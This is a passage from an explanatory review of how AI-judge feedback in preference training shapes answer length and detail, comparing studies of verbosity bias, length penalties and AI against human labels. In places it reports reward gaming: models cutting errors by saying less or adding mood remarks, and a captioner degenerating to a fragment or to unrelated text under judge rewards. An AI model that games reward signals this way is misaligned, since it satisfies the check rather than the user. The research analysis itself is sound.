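| The same long answer, but with the plate's colour wrong | 5 | 1 | −1 |
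| "A glass table." | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The first two answers tie, so they form no pair, and training doesn't teach the model to prefer the relevant answer to the rambling one. The last two also tie, although one answers the question correctly and gets a detail nobody asked about wrong, while the other answers the question incorrectly. The score covers only one of Grice's maxims, quality, and only the part of it that concerns truth.

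Counting errors has the side effect of favoring answers that make fewer claims, because each claim is another chance to be wrong. If each claim had an independent 5% chance of rejection, an answer with 2 claims would beat one with 12 in about 43% of comparisons, lose in about 5%, and tie in the rest. In *AMBER*, a test of hallucination, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) cut models' descriptions off at different points and found that longer versions covered more of the objects in the picture but also contained more hallucinations. Unless something offsets this effect, this kind of feedback should make a model say less.

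Before training, Yu and colleagues dropped pairs in which the preferred answer was too short, until preferred and rejected answers differed in length by less than one word on average. They designed the feedback to be neutral on length, so it is unlikely to have caused a strong preference for long answers.

Although the feedback is neutral on length, a model could still reduce its errors by replacing facts with remarks about mood. Of two answers with the same number of words, the one with fewer checkable statements has fewer chances to be wrong, and the splitting step discards opinions, including remarks about mood. The supplement to *RLAIF-V* includes a description by the trained 7-billion-parameter model of a truck crowded with people in red hats. The description mentions the truck's "lively and vibrant vibe" and closes with the atmosphere of fun and group activity. Such remarks do no harm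 by the standard of quality, but they are poor by the standards of quantity and relation.

The researchers also tried two other scoring methods that would have treated length differently. One used the percentage of claims rejected. An answer with one error in ten claims would then beat one with one error in five, so a model could improve its score by adding safe, obvious truths. People agreed with 83.3% of the pairs built this way, compared with 96.7% of those based on the number of rejected claims.

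In the other alternative, the labelling model graded each answer as a whole. Its instructions gave a point for relevance to the user's question, but they also gave points for being detailed and comprehensive. Humans agreed with only 66.7% of the resulting pairs. Training on them reduced the share of the model's descriptions that contained invented objects only from 54.5% to 53.1%, while the same amount of training with claim splitting reduced it to 20.6%. The open models of the time were much better at checking single facts than at grading whole answers, so the claim-by-claim method was more reliable, even though it ignored relevance.

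The agreement figures include ties, because an evaluator "agreed" with a pair if the preferred answer was at least as good as the other. The percentages are also consistent with a sample of only 30 pairs, though even then a gap of 29 to 20 would be unlikely to arise by chance.

### What the training achieved

The method worked well at reducing hallucinations, its main target. Yu and colleagues started from the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 and used a 34-billion-parameter LLaVA model as the labeller. The share of detailed descriptions with at least one invented object fell from 54.5% to 10.5%. When people checked a mixed set of 146 descriptions and answers for errors of any kind, the share with a hallucination fell from 67.1% to 44.5%. Scores on a general test of visual reasoning rose slightly.

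Yao and colleagues trained MiniCPM-V with less AI feedback, which they used in the last of three phases, after pre-training and supervised fine-tuning. They sampled 10 answers to each prompt, had the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA model check the claims in them, and produced 6,000 preference pairs from 3,000 images. Their introduction also credits RLHF-V, a related method based on human corrections, but the training recipe describes only AI feedback. They don't mention the filter that evened out the lengths of the answers. If they left it out, the error count would have favoured shorter answers.

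Yao and colleagues also compared the model with and without this phase, which the referring-expression study did not do. The phase modestly reduced the fault it was meant to correct, with the share of descriptions containing invented objects falling from 13.1% to 10.3%. Most general scores moved by about a point or less. The phase could have changed the model's style more than its accuracy, though that would be surprising because the feedback took no account of style. The paper gives no answer lengths for the two versions.

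### Answer lengths before and after

The *RLAIF-V* paper and its supplement don't compare answer lengths before and after training either, but they do contain one indirect clue. A model trained with DPO can also score answers, because its training implies a reward for any answer. The researchers used their 12-billion-parameter model this way to choose the best of 64 answers written by LLaVA-1.5. The chosen answers were on average 7.7 words shorter than ordinary samples. Yu and colleagues attribute this to DPO adding up a score over all the words of an answer. When they averaged over the words instead, the chosen answers were 3.9 words longer than ordinary samples. Neither number suggests a strong learned preference for length.

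In *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, Lee (2026) directly compared the RLAIF-V project's published 7-billion-parameter model with the LLaVA model it started from, asking both to describe 500 photographs in detail.

| | Before AI feedback | After AI feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Words per description | 89.7 | 93.4 |
| Kinds of object named per description | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Share of the objects present that it named | 80.5% | 68.4% |
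| Share of the named kinds that were not in the picture | 26.4% | 7.4% |

Descriptions grew by about four words, or 4%, which is far too little to explain the gap between MiniCPM-V's descriptions and people's. But the content changed a good deal, as one would expect from the loophole. The trained model named one fewer kind of object per description. Judging by the figures in the table, roughly two thirds of the names it dropped were errors, and the rest were real objects.

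Lee showed how thinly the remaining content was spread by changing the length of the models' descriptions. Language models end an answer by producing a special stop symbol, and Lee made that symbol more likely so that the original model would finish early. Cut off at about 52 words, the original model had named as large a share of the objects present as the trained model did in 93 words, though 7.7% of its object mentions were false, against 3.4% for the trained model. Lee also made the stop symbol less likely in the trained model, to see whether longer descriptions would include the missing objects. The descriptions grew by about five words, and only 6 of the 93 extra object mentions across the whole set named a new kind of object.

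One of Lee's measurements does support the suggestion that AI feedback discourages a model from stopping. Given the original model's descriptions, the trained model assigned a much lower probability to the text ending at the close of a sentence. Other forms of preference training on the same LLaVA model, with rewards or pairs built differently, mostly shortened its descriptions instead, to between 75 and 84 words in three cases. So something in the RLAIF-V recipe, possibly the removal of short preferred answers, may have slightly encouraged the model to continue.

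Models trained against hallucination often mention fewer objects in answers of similar length. *CHiP* (2025), another form of DPO with this aim, left answer lengths about the same but lowered the share of objects mentioned. In the outputs examined, the model tended to skip objects that were hard to make out. Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, compared a range of methods and found none that both minimised hallucination and maximised coverage.

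Lee's experiment is a before-and-after test, but its task can't settle the question about MiniCPM-V. The prompt asked for detail, so 93 words may have been what the user wanted. Counting kinds of object also misses colours, positions and actions, some of which might be useful to a listener. Lee asked only the original model to be brief. In the referring-expression study, MiniCPM-V stood out from the LLaVA models mainly because it kept more of its unneeded words when asked to be brief. Nobody has tested whether AI feedback weakens a model's response to that request.

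### Other reasons for long descriptions

The original model, LLaVA-1.5, still wrote about 74 words when asked to describe an image "briefly", compared with 90 when asked for detail. It had not yet received any AI feedback, so its tendency to write long descriptions must have come from earlier training.

MiniCPM-V's earlier training offers an obvious source. Yao and colleagues divided its supervised fine-tuning into two parts. The first used traditional datasets with short answers, including 560,000 short captions and 570,000 items from RefCOCO, a collection of images with human referring expressions. The second was meant to make the model better at "generating detailed responses", and its largest component was 1.9 million examples of longer instructions and conversations about images. Yao and colleagues put the parts in that order because data near the end of training has more influence on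 a model's style. MiniCPM-V therefore learned the human habit of naming an object in a few words first, and learned to answer at length just before training on its 6,000 preference pairs.

MiniCPM-V was fine-tuned partly on answers from strong models such as GPT-4, which it learned to imitate. A model can become wordy by imitating AI-written answers, without any training on AI judgements. The second part of the fine-tuning data also included LLaVA's own instruction data, which could help explain why LLaVA-34B, with no preference training, was about as wordy as MiniCPM-V.

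The prompts used to collect feedback may have preserved the model's tendency to give long answers. Yu and colleagues drew on a range of visual questions but added prompts that call for long descriptions. When all the sampled answers to a prompt are long, every preference pair compares two long answers. DPO can then teach the model which details to get right, but the pairs contain no short answers for the model to learn from.

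### Caption training that rewards detail

Other developers have used AI rewards specifically to get fuller descriptions. In an early example, *VLRM*, Dzabraev, Kunitsyn and Ivanyuta (2024) trained a captioning model by reinforcement learning, with rewards from CLIP and a similar model. Their tuned model wrote "longer and more comprehensive descriptions", which they counted as a success. The reward makes such descriptions likely, since CLIP's ratings don't account for relevance.

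In later projects, the judge's instructions included the preference for detail. In *Unifying Vision-Language Latents for Zero-label Image Caption Enhancement* (2025), an AI judge compares a new caption with a human one and grades it from A to E. An A requires the caption to capture "all key details", a B allows minor omissions, and a C means the caption lacks specificity. No grade mentions unneeded detail, so a caption can lose marks for omissions or errors but not for saying too much. One of the two models was prompted for a description "in the shortest form", but the grading scale had no credit for brevity.

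Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *CapRL*, replaced the judge's opinion with a test of usefulness. For each of about 75,000 images, a large model wrote multiple-choice questions, and the researchers kept only those that a smaller model could answer with the image but not without it. During training, the captioning model describes an image, and a text-only model that can't see the image answers the questions from the caption:

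reward = correct answers ÷ questions asked

If the question is about the colour of a frisbee, the caption is rewarded for containing "red frisbee". The captioning model never receives the questions, so any visible detail might matter, and there is no penalty for extra words. Using captions from the 3-billion-parameter model trained this way, another model answered 48.3% of questions correctly across a set of benchmarks. This was up from 39.9% before training and matched the result for a model with 72 billion parameters.

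Long captions suit the purpose Xing and colleagues had in mind. They used the model to describe five million images as training data for other vision-language models, where any detail missing from a caption is lost. But nothing in the reward would teach the model to give a shorter description to someone who only wants to know which frisbee to pick up. *CapRL++* (2026) extends the method to dense descriptions of images and video, with the same emphasis on coverage.

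Xing and colleagues also trained two copies of their starting model, each on feedback from a different AI judge. One judge had learned mostly from short captions written for image generators, and under its scores the captions shrank until the model produced only the fragment ":description". The other was an ordinary vision-language model, and it favoured wordy captions so consistently that the copy learned to write long passages unrelated to the image. Both runs used the same starting model, images and training algorithm, so the choice of judge alone pushed caption length to opposite extremes.

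## Whether AI judges prefer longer answers than people do

In the captioning experiment, one AI judge favoured very short captions and the other very long ones. Most judges of ordinary answers are less extreme. People often prefer longer answers too, so this preference isn't necessarily a fault in an AI judge. When the judge replaces people in preference training, its preference for length matters if it is stronger than theirs.

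Researchers measure verbosity bias against two standards. Some compare the judge's choices with people's. Others write pairs of answers that are equally good but differ in length, and count any preference for the longer one as bias. If people favour length too, a judge can match them perfectly and still count as biased by the second standard.

### GPT-4 in 2023

*Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments. In the first, a small open model, Vicuna-7B, wrote 100 answers to each of three creative prompts: a travel blog post about Hawaii, an email to a professor about a paper, and a blog post comparing smartphones. GPT-4 then compared pairs of answers to the same prompt, once in each order. The researchers recorded a draw unless it chose the same answer both times.

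GPT-4 tended to choose the longer answer, and almost always did when the difference in length was large. The pattern varied with the prompt, and for the smartphone post its choices were erratic when the two answers were close in length. Saito and colleagues point out that this experiment can't establish a bias, because the longer answers may have been better. For example, a longer post about Hawaii may cover more of the attractions the prompt asked for. The experiment used only creative prompts, partly because answers to other kinds varied too little in length, so the result may not extend to factual questions.

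The second experiment used human choices as the standard. HH-RLHF is a public collection of conversations with an AI assistant, in which people chose the better of two answers. When GPT-4 judged the same pairs, it usually agreed with people who had chosen the longer answer, but agreement was low when they had chosen the shorter one, because GPT-4 often picked the longer one in those cases too. The errors of a judge that favours longer answers are therefore concentrated in the cases where people preferred the shorter one.

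Saito and colleagues leave the cause open but suggest that the models may have learned this preference from human data. People in HH-RLHF chose the longer answer more often than not, so a model that imitates such choices can match them fairly well by picking the longer answer, without assessing how helpful each one is.

### A measure of verbosity bias

Saito and colleagues turn the difference in agreement into a score:

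verbosity bias = P(judge disagrees | people chose the shorter answer) − P(judge disagrees | people chose the longer answer)

The score is zero if the judge disagrees with people equally often in both cases, positive if it favours longer answers, and negative if it favours shorter ones. The next table applies the formula to two invented judges and 100 pairs of answers. People chose the longer answer in 80 pairs and the shorter in 20.

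| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements when people chose the longer answer (80 pairs) | 4 | 10 |
| Disagreements when people chose the shorter answer (20 pairs) | 9 | 10 |
| Verbosity bias | 9/20 − 4/80 = 0.40 | 10/20 − 10/80 = 0.375 |
| Pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer | 85 | 80 |

The two scores are almost the same, but judge A chooses longer answers more often than people do, while judge B chooses them as often as people do. Judge B's score is high because its ten mistakes in each group are a large share of 20 pairs but a small share of 80. A positive score therefore doesn't prove that a judge chooses longer answers more often than people do overall.

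Training on Judge A's choices would push a model towards longer answers. Judge B picks the shorter answer the right number of times, but half of those picks are in the wrong pairs, so a model trained on its choices would learn less about when to be brief.

GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428. These scores alone can't show whether the models resembled judge A or judge B. The measure also treats a length difference of two words the same as one of two hundred. Saito and colleagues recommend also plotting agreement against the difference in length.

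They also describe earlier studies in which the bias depended on the task. When researchers padded lists by repeating items, GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model preferred the padded list more than 90% of the time, but GPT-4 did so less than 10%. In another study, GPT-4 gave shorter summaries higher marks for faithfulness and coverage when it graded them one at a time.

### People favour length too

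*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) compared human and AI judgements on a much larger scale. Native speakers of ten Indian languages judged answers from 30 models to questions about health, finance and local culture. Three people voted on each of 21,690 pairs of answers, and GPT-4-32K, a version of GPT-4 that accepts longer texts, judged the same pairs.

Both the people and GPT-4 chose the longer answer somewhat more often than chance. When the answers differed by 40 to 100 words, GPT-4 chose the longer one about 60% of the time, and people favoured longer answers slightly more than GPT-4 did. The preference weakened when the difference exceeded 100 words. Watts and colleagues suspect that very long answers often contained gibberish, because many of the models wrote these languages poorly.

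This result is compatible with Saito and colleagues' positive scores. Watts and colleagues counted how often each side chose the longer answer, while Saito and colleagues compared how often GPT-4 disagreed with people when they preferred the longer answer and when they preferred the shorter one. Like judge B, GPT-4 could choose longer answers no more often than people do and still have a higher rate of disagreement when people preferred the shorter answer. The studies also used different languages and questions, which may explain the difference instead.

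Longer answers may appeal to both people and models because they usually contain more information. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) propose that an answer's quality rises with the sum of its *desirability* and its *information mass*. Desirability covers traits that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which they estimate with a statistical measure called conditional entropy. In their account, length matters mainly because it tends to increase information mass.

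Hu and colleagues tested this on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions on which an AI judge compares a model's answers with reference answers. GPT-4 wrote both sets of answers and also judged them, so its ordinary answers score 50% by definition. When the researchers repeated each answer three times, which added length but no information, the win rate fell below 50%. Answers full of broad, unrelated details did much worse than ordinary ones. The win rate rose when the researchers asked GPT-4 for detailed answers and fell when they asked for concise ones. GPT-4's judgments evidently depended on more than the number of words.

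People preferred the concise answers to the reference answers 10.8% of the time, compared with 16.0% for GPT-4. But GPT-4 also preferred the detailed answers more often than people did, at 65.8% against 61.6%, so neither consistently favoured length more than the other.

Hu and colleagues explain why longer answers win, but they don't address whether those answers should win. Information mass includes any information, whether or not the person asking has a use for it. A waiter who recites the whole drinks menu provides more information than one who offers the iced coffee. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, which asked whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 preferred a discussion of more than 500 words, while people preferred a much shorter answer.

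### Five judges on padded and truncated answers

More recent judges differ from one another. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five of them between April and June 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 (14 May 2025 version), Llama 3.3 70B, and whichever version of GPT-4o OpenAI was serving at the time. Newer frontier models have since replaced all five.

Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a short answer (64 words on average) and a padded version (178 words on average) for each of 50 questions. The padding was supposed to add no new facts, so a fair judge should call a tie. Soumik's score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one, so +1 would mean that it always chose the longer. The first column of results is for a minimal prompt, and the other two are for more elaborate instructions.

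| Judge | Minimal prompt | Step-by-step analysis | Analysis plus scoring rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

With only 50 pairs, a small score could easily be due to chance. Llama chose the longer answer in 22 more pairs than the shorter one, which is very unlikely to be chance. Claude's −0.12 amounts to a difference of six pairs. If Claude called no ties, it chose the shorter answer 28 times and the longer one 22 times, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time. This is weak evidence that Claude preferred shorter answers, but Claude clearly didn't share Llama's preference for padding.

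Soumik also took 25 thorough answers, averaging 485 words, and cut them off at about 40% of their length. Every judge chose the full answer over the shortened one at least 88% of the time. Under the minimal prompt, then, Claude and GPT-4o preferred a longer answer when the extra text was useful and showed no clear preference when it was padding.

No human raters compared the padded pairs, so these scores can't show whether the judges liked padding more than people would. Soumik compared judges with people only on formatting. On 30 pairs with the same content, two people preferred the version with headings and lists an average of 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o preferred it at least 73% of the time. AI judges can therefore differ from people on formatting even when they don't differ on length.

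### Judges that look at images

Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, studied AI judges of answers to questions about images. They distinguish length from *informativeness*, which is how far an answer goes beyond a minimal reply by adding explanations, facts, context or examples. GPT-4o labelled the more informative answer in each pair, and the researchers compared how often a judge agreed with people when people had chosen that answer and when they had chosen the other. Saito and colleagues used the same kind of measure for length.

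On the first of two benchmarks, GPT-4o agreed with people on 85.3% of the pairs in which they chose the more informative answer, but on only 26.3% of the pairs in which they chose the less informative one. The difference is 59 points, compared with 33 when the pairs are divided by length instead. People chose the more informative answer in 68% of all pairs. Given these agreement rates, GPT-4o must have chosen it in about 82%, so, like judge A, it favoured more informative answers more than people did overall.

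When the answers were made nearly equal in length, GPT-4o's difference fell only to 45 points, and the difference for a 34-billion-parameter LLaVA model fell from 60 to 37. The RLAIF-V project used a LLaVA model of that size to label its training data, and this result supports its decision to ask the model about single facts instead of whole answers.

One of Zou and colleagues' examples asks for the name of a park, but the photograph doesn't show the name. The judge preferred an answer with an made-up name to one saying the name was unknown. When the researchers asked the same model directly, it correctly replied that the image didn't show the name. Judges also made little use of the images. Removing them lowered GPT-4o's overall agreement with people only from 66.5% to 65.5%.

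Zou and colleagues didn't test referring expressions, but a judge like this would probably evaluate them poorly. It can't tell that "the cupcake at the back" is enough to identify the right one unless it checks where the other cupcakes are. Otherwise, it may prefer a description full of colours and decorations simply because it contains more detail.

### Whether written instructions help

Part of the preference for detail may come from the judges' instructions. According to Zou and colleagues, common judging prompts ask for accuracy, helpfulness, relevance, "depth, and level of detail". Soumik's scoring rubric covers accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. Neither includes leaving out what the reader doesn't need, so a judge that follows the instructions has more reason to reward extra material than to penalize it.

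More elaborate instructions can also increase verbosity bias. In Soumik's tests, asking for step-by-step analysis, without a rubric, raised GPT-4o's bias from −0.04 to +0.26, possibly because a judge that lists the merits of each answer finds more to list in a longer one. Claude's bias rose from −0.12 under the minimal prompt to +0.06 with step-by-step analysis and +0.14 with both analysis and the rubric. But the combined prompt, run with the answers in both orders, also raised Claude's agreement with human choices on 400 ordinary comparisons from 58.0% to 69.5%. A developer who selected prompts only for agreement with people would choose this one, and might not notice that it had made the judge more favourable to padding.

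A developer can instead ask for concision in the rubric, as the checklist that Lambert reproduces does. That will help only if the judge can recognise unnecessary detail. In *Language Models in Dialogue*, Miehling, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024) adapted Grice's maxims, including the one against unnecessary detail, for conversations between people and AI. They had three open models check 1,000 conversations against these and other maxims, and labelled 50 by hand for comparison.

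The models often confused one maxim with another. In one conversation, a user asked which wires to cut to damage a car engine, and the assistant explained. The reply was harmful but on topic, yet Llama 3 70B marked it as a change of subject because the assistant shouldn't help someone damage a car. Miehling and colleagues attribute such errors to training that stresses harmlessness. If this judge's relevance scores were used in preference training, they would partly reward something other than relevance.

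In *Not What, But How*, Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026) used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to label whether answers to questions from Reddit followed each maxim. Two people then checked 150 of the labelled answers. The next table gives the percentage of labels each person considered correct.

| Maxim | First checker | Second checker |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 94 | 92 |
| Quantity | 71 | 82 |
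| Relation | 51 | 73 |
| Manner | 71 | 84 |

The high figures for quality are less impressive than they look, because the judge assessed whether an answer seemed genuine and reliable, not whether it was true. The labels for relation were no better than chance by the first checker's standard. The second checker rated them more favorably, which suggests that people disagree about relevance. Pawar and colleagues also warn that communities differ in how much they value brevity and directness, so a judge may count an answer as too long when its intended readers would find it polite.

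Larger judges have related problems. *CompliBench* (2026) tested whether models could find breaches of written guidelines in customer dialogues, and even frontier models had only modest accuracy. They missed real breaches and penalised turns that followed the guidelines, mostly because they misjudged which guideline applied. In *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning* (2026), a language model checked utterances for breaches of the maxims. It found at least one breach in more than 90% of even the baseline utterances, although, like people, it reported breaches of manner most often. A judge that finds fault with nearly everything is little help in deciding which of two answers says too much.

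*How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (Sieker and Zarrieß, 2026) compared how well 14 models judged language with how well they produced it, using the same test items for both. In one task, a model either chose between wordings such as "a sun" and "the sun" or judged whether a sentence with one of them was appropriate. Many models were better at judging language than at producing it. This is encouraging, because AI feedback should be most useful when a model's judgements contain information that its own answers lack.

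However, the tasks covered false assumptions, small choices of wording and logical deduction, but none tested how much to say. The judge also had an advantage on false assumptions, because its prompt stated the assumption that the speaker had to notice unaided. Checking for a known fault is much easier than deciding which of two full answers better suits a reader. None of these studies compares a judge's choices with and without an instruction to penalise unnecessary detail, so it is uncertain how useful that instruction is in preference training.

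### What a length penalty can correct

Another remedy is to leave the judge alone and adjust its scores:

corrected score = judge's score − λ × number of words

Here λ is the penalty for each word. Suppose one person asks a pharmacy's AI assistant when the shop closes, and another asks how to take a new medicine. Each question has a short answer and one that is 50 words longer. The longer answer is one point worse for the first person and one point better for the second. The table gives the longer answer's advantage over the short one according to two invented judges, before and after a penalty of 0.04 points per word, or 2 points for the extra 50 words.

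| Question | True advantage | Judge C | Judge C, corrected | Judge D | Judge D, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing time | −1 | +1 | −1 | +2 | 0 |
| New medicine | +1 | +3 | +1 | +2 | 0 |

Judge C distinguishes between the two requests but adds a bonus of 0.04 for every word. The penalty cancels this bonus, so the corrected scores are right for both people. Judge D gives the longer answer the same advantage whoever is asking, so the two answers tie in both cases after the correction. A smaller penalty would make the longer answer win both times, and a larger one would make the shorter answer win. No value of λ would give each person the answer they need, because the penalty depends only on word count and Judge D's scores don't reflect the difference between the requests. The correction can bring average length down to the human level, but it adds no information about when a short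 answer is better.

Real judges' length preferences are probably harder to correct for than judge C's. Saito and colleagues found that the relation between length and GPT-4's choices varied from prompt to prompt, which they note makes it hard to correct afterwards. Length is also a poor sign of whether a message says enough. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026) examined messages that a model had to act on as the builder in a shared task. Longer messages were barely more successful than shorter ones, and the shortest weren't reliably worse.

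Hu and colleagues' results show how a correction for length can go too far. AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate uses a statistical model to estimate and remove the effect of length on the judge's choices. Hu and colleagues compared this rate with human choices for GPT-4's concise and detailed answers. The figures are win rates in per cent.

| GPT-4's answers | People | GPT-4 as judge | GPT-4 as judge, length-controlled |
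|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 |

In both rows, the correction moved the result further from people's choices. It removed a preference that people shared with the judge, along with any bias that only the judge had.

Hu and colleagues propose comparing each answer with a reference answer of similar length instead. With that change, people preferred the concise answers 29.6% of the time and GPT-4 did 28.4% of the time. This close agreement helps rank models fairly. But the comparison tests whether a concise answer is good for its length, not whether the person needed a concise one, which is the point of the maxim of quantity.

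*In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues that the maxims apply to many kinds of conversation, but that what satisfies them varies from one kind to another. A model can learn this from a judge only if the judge's choices vary with the kind of conversation too. For the pharmacy, the training data would need pairs in which the judge prefers a full explanation when someone asks about a medicine and a short answer when someone asks about closing time.

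## Training on AI labels compared with training on human labels

Lee and colleagues come close to isolating the effect of the label source. They trained copies of one model on the same pairs of answers, using labels from an AI judge for one copy and labels from people for another.

### The same summaries with two sets of labels

The main task was to summarise Reddit posts. The starting model was a small version of Google's PaLM 2, which the researchers had fine-tuned on posts and their summaries. OpenAI had already collected about 92,000 comparisons in which people chose between two summaries of a post. One reward model learned from those human choices, and the other learned from the largest PaLM 2 model's own labels for the same pairs. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the starting model against each reward model. The comparison was imperfect because they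 used an AI judge's opinion to help pick the final version of both trained models.

The AI judge had to assess summaries for coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, and explain its reasoning before choosing one. A summary could lose credit under coverage for omitting important information. The instructions described a summary as a shorter text with the essence of the original, but none of the four criteria penalised unneeded detail. For a second task, helpful dialogue, the judge only had to choose the most helpful and honest response.

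People then compared the trained models' answers with each other and with the starting model's. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the first-named model won, before and after correcting for length.

| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, corrected | Dialogue | Dialogue, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels against starting model | 71 | 59 | 63 | 61 |
| Human labels against starting model | 73 | 61 | 64 | 61 |
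| AI labels against human labels | 50 | 47 | 52 | 50 |

Before the correction, the difference between training on AI labels and training on human labels was not statistically significant on either of the first two tasks. But on a third task, harmless dialogue, people rated 88% of responses harmless after training on AI labels, compared with 76% after training on human labels.

Both kinds of training made summaries longer. The starting model's summaries averaged 132 characters, compared with 161 (22% longer) after training on human labels and 164 (24% longer) after training on AI labels.

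To correct for length, Lee and colleagues estimated how a summary's chance of winning a comparison depended on the ratio of the two summaries' lengths, then calculated the chance for summaries of equal length. This removed about half of each trained model's lead over the starting model. Some of the extra length was useful, though. In one post, the writer had bought a used computer and a monitor and asked "Who is right here, me or my mother?" The starting model's 18-word summary left out the question. The model trained on human labels included it in a 40-word summary, and the model trained on AI labels included it in a 48-word summary. The 48-word summary also mentioned that some of the money came from a card the family shares, which bears on the dispute, and that the mother worries about being ripped off, which is less relevant. It mistakenly gave the combined price of the computer and monitor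 as the price of the computer.

People liked the summaries from both methods equally, even though the reward model trained on human labels predicted human choices more accurately. On choices that neither reward model had seen in training, it agreed with people 79.3% of the time, compared with 74.2% for the one trained on AI labels. In another experiment, the researchers trained two models on AI labels produced with different prompts. People preferred the summaries from the model whose labels agreed with them slightly more often (78.0% against 76.1%), but the reward model trained on those labels agreed with people less often (74.2% against 77.9%). A reward model's agreement with people is therefore an unreliable guide to how well the model trained with it will write.

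### What the raters could detect

Each rater ranked several summaries of a post by quality, without ties. Raters could see the original post, so they could notice false statements, clumsy sentences, missing main points and irrelevant remarks. Lee and colleagues noticed that the model trained on human labels sometimes invented plausible facts, such as the writer's age, while the model trained on AI labels sometimes wrote run-on sentences or ended with "How do I get over this?" when the post contained no such question. But when people ranked 70 examples for accuracy, coverage and coherence, the models did not differ significantly.

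The raters were poorly placed to judge whether a summary contained the right amount of information. They had just read the post and could fill the gaps in a terse summary, whereas people usually read a summary because they haven't read the original.

The experiment also could not detect speaker adaptation, because nobody varied the reader's purpose. Someone deciding whether to open the post about the computer needs only the gist, while someone giving advice from the summary alone needs to know about the family card. In the dialogue task, raters ranked several possible replies without seeing what the user would have done with any of them. Equal win rates could also hide different faults. If one model padded its summaries about as often as the other invented facts, raters might have preferred each half the time.

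### How training enlarges a slight preference

In the red mug example, a score just 0.2 higher was enough to make the model favour the long phrase. A judge can produce a gap of that size by picking the longer of two equally good answers in 55% of comparisons, since ln(0.55/0.45) is about 0.20. If the model gave the two answers equally often before training, the odds afterwards are:

odds of the long answer after training = (0.55/0.45)^(1/β)

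If β, the weight on the drift penalty, were 1, the trained model would give the long answer 55% of the time, as often as the judge chose it. Developers usually set β much lower. With β at 0.1, as in the mug example, the model gives the long answer 88% of the time.

| Judge picks the long answer | Model gives it after training, β = 0.1 | Model gives it after training, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
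| 52% | 69% | 83% |
| 55% | 88% | 98% |
| 60% | 98% | over 99.9% |

The calculation applies to both human and AI labels. It also implies that a small difference between two judges can become a large difference between the models trained on their labels. If a judge has no preference for length, the model gives the long answer 50% of the time, but this rises to 69% if the judge picks the long answer 52% of the time. The three-character difference in Lee and colleagues' summaries therefore suggests that PaLM 2 and people favoured length to a similar degree on that task.

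Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured this growth with real labels. They used reinforcement learning to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preferences. For WebGPT, people compared long answers to general questions. The second set ranked answers from the technical forum Stack Exchange by readers' upvotes. For RLCD, the third, a model wrote one answer under a prompt for a good response and the other under a prompt for a bad one, so no judge compared them. Lengths are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

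| Collection | Pairs in which the longer answer is preferred | Average length before training | Average length after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (human choices) | 55.7% | 100 | 230 |
| Stack Exchange (upvotes) | 59.6% | 203 | 257 |
| RLCD (prompted good and bad answers) | 63.1% | 59 | 94 |

The human choices in WebGPT showed the weakest preference for length, but training on them produced the largest increase in length. The Stack Exchange answers could not get much longer because they started close to the length limit.

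Part of the growth in answer length began in the reward model. The one trained on WebGPT matched only 61.5% of held-out human choices, but its scores were strongly correlated with length (0.72). Singhal and colleagues found that reward models learned little from most comparisons, and that their most confident predictions favored the longer answer even when people had chosen the shorter one. Among answers of similar length, the average score hardly changed after training on WebGPT, and only 2% of the overall improvement in reward came from anything other than longer answers.

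The results of changing the drift penalty partly supported the simple calculation. Tripling the penalty from 0.04 to 0.12 shortened the average WebGPT answer from 230 tokens to 120, but made almost no difference on the other two collections.

The researchers also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting model beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for ordinary training. AI judges made these comparisons, so their own preference for length may have inflated both figures. But training towards a length target must have changed the content as well as the length, because when the researchers took the longest of eight answers from the starting model, the answers were even longer (141 tokens against 118) and won only 48% of the time.

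Correcting the data for length worked well on Stack Exchange. Researchers removed pairs until longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. The model trained on the remaining pairs averaged 148 tokens, fewer than the starting model's 203, and AI judges preferred its answers to those from ordinary training 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the same procedure produced a reward model that barely beat chance. Balancing the lengths can remove the easy link between length and winning, but the remaining comparisons must contain something else the model can learn.

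### Repeated training on AI judgements

Developers often repeat preference training, with the latest model writing the answers for the next round. If β is 0.1 and the judge picks the long answer in 52% of comparisons in every round, the model in the simple example gives the long answer 69% of the time after one round, 83% after two and 92% after three.

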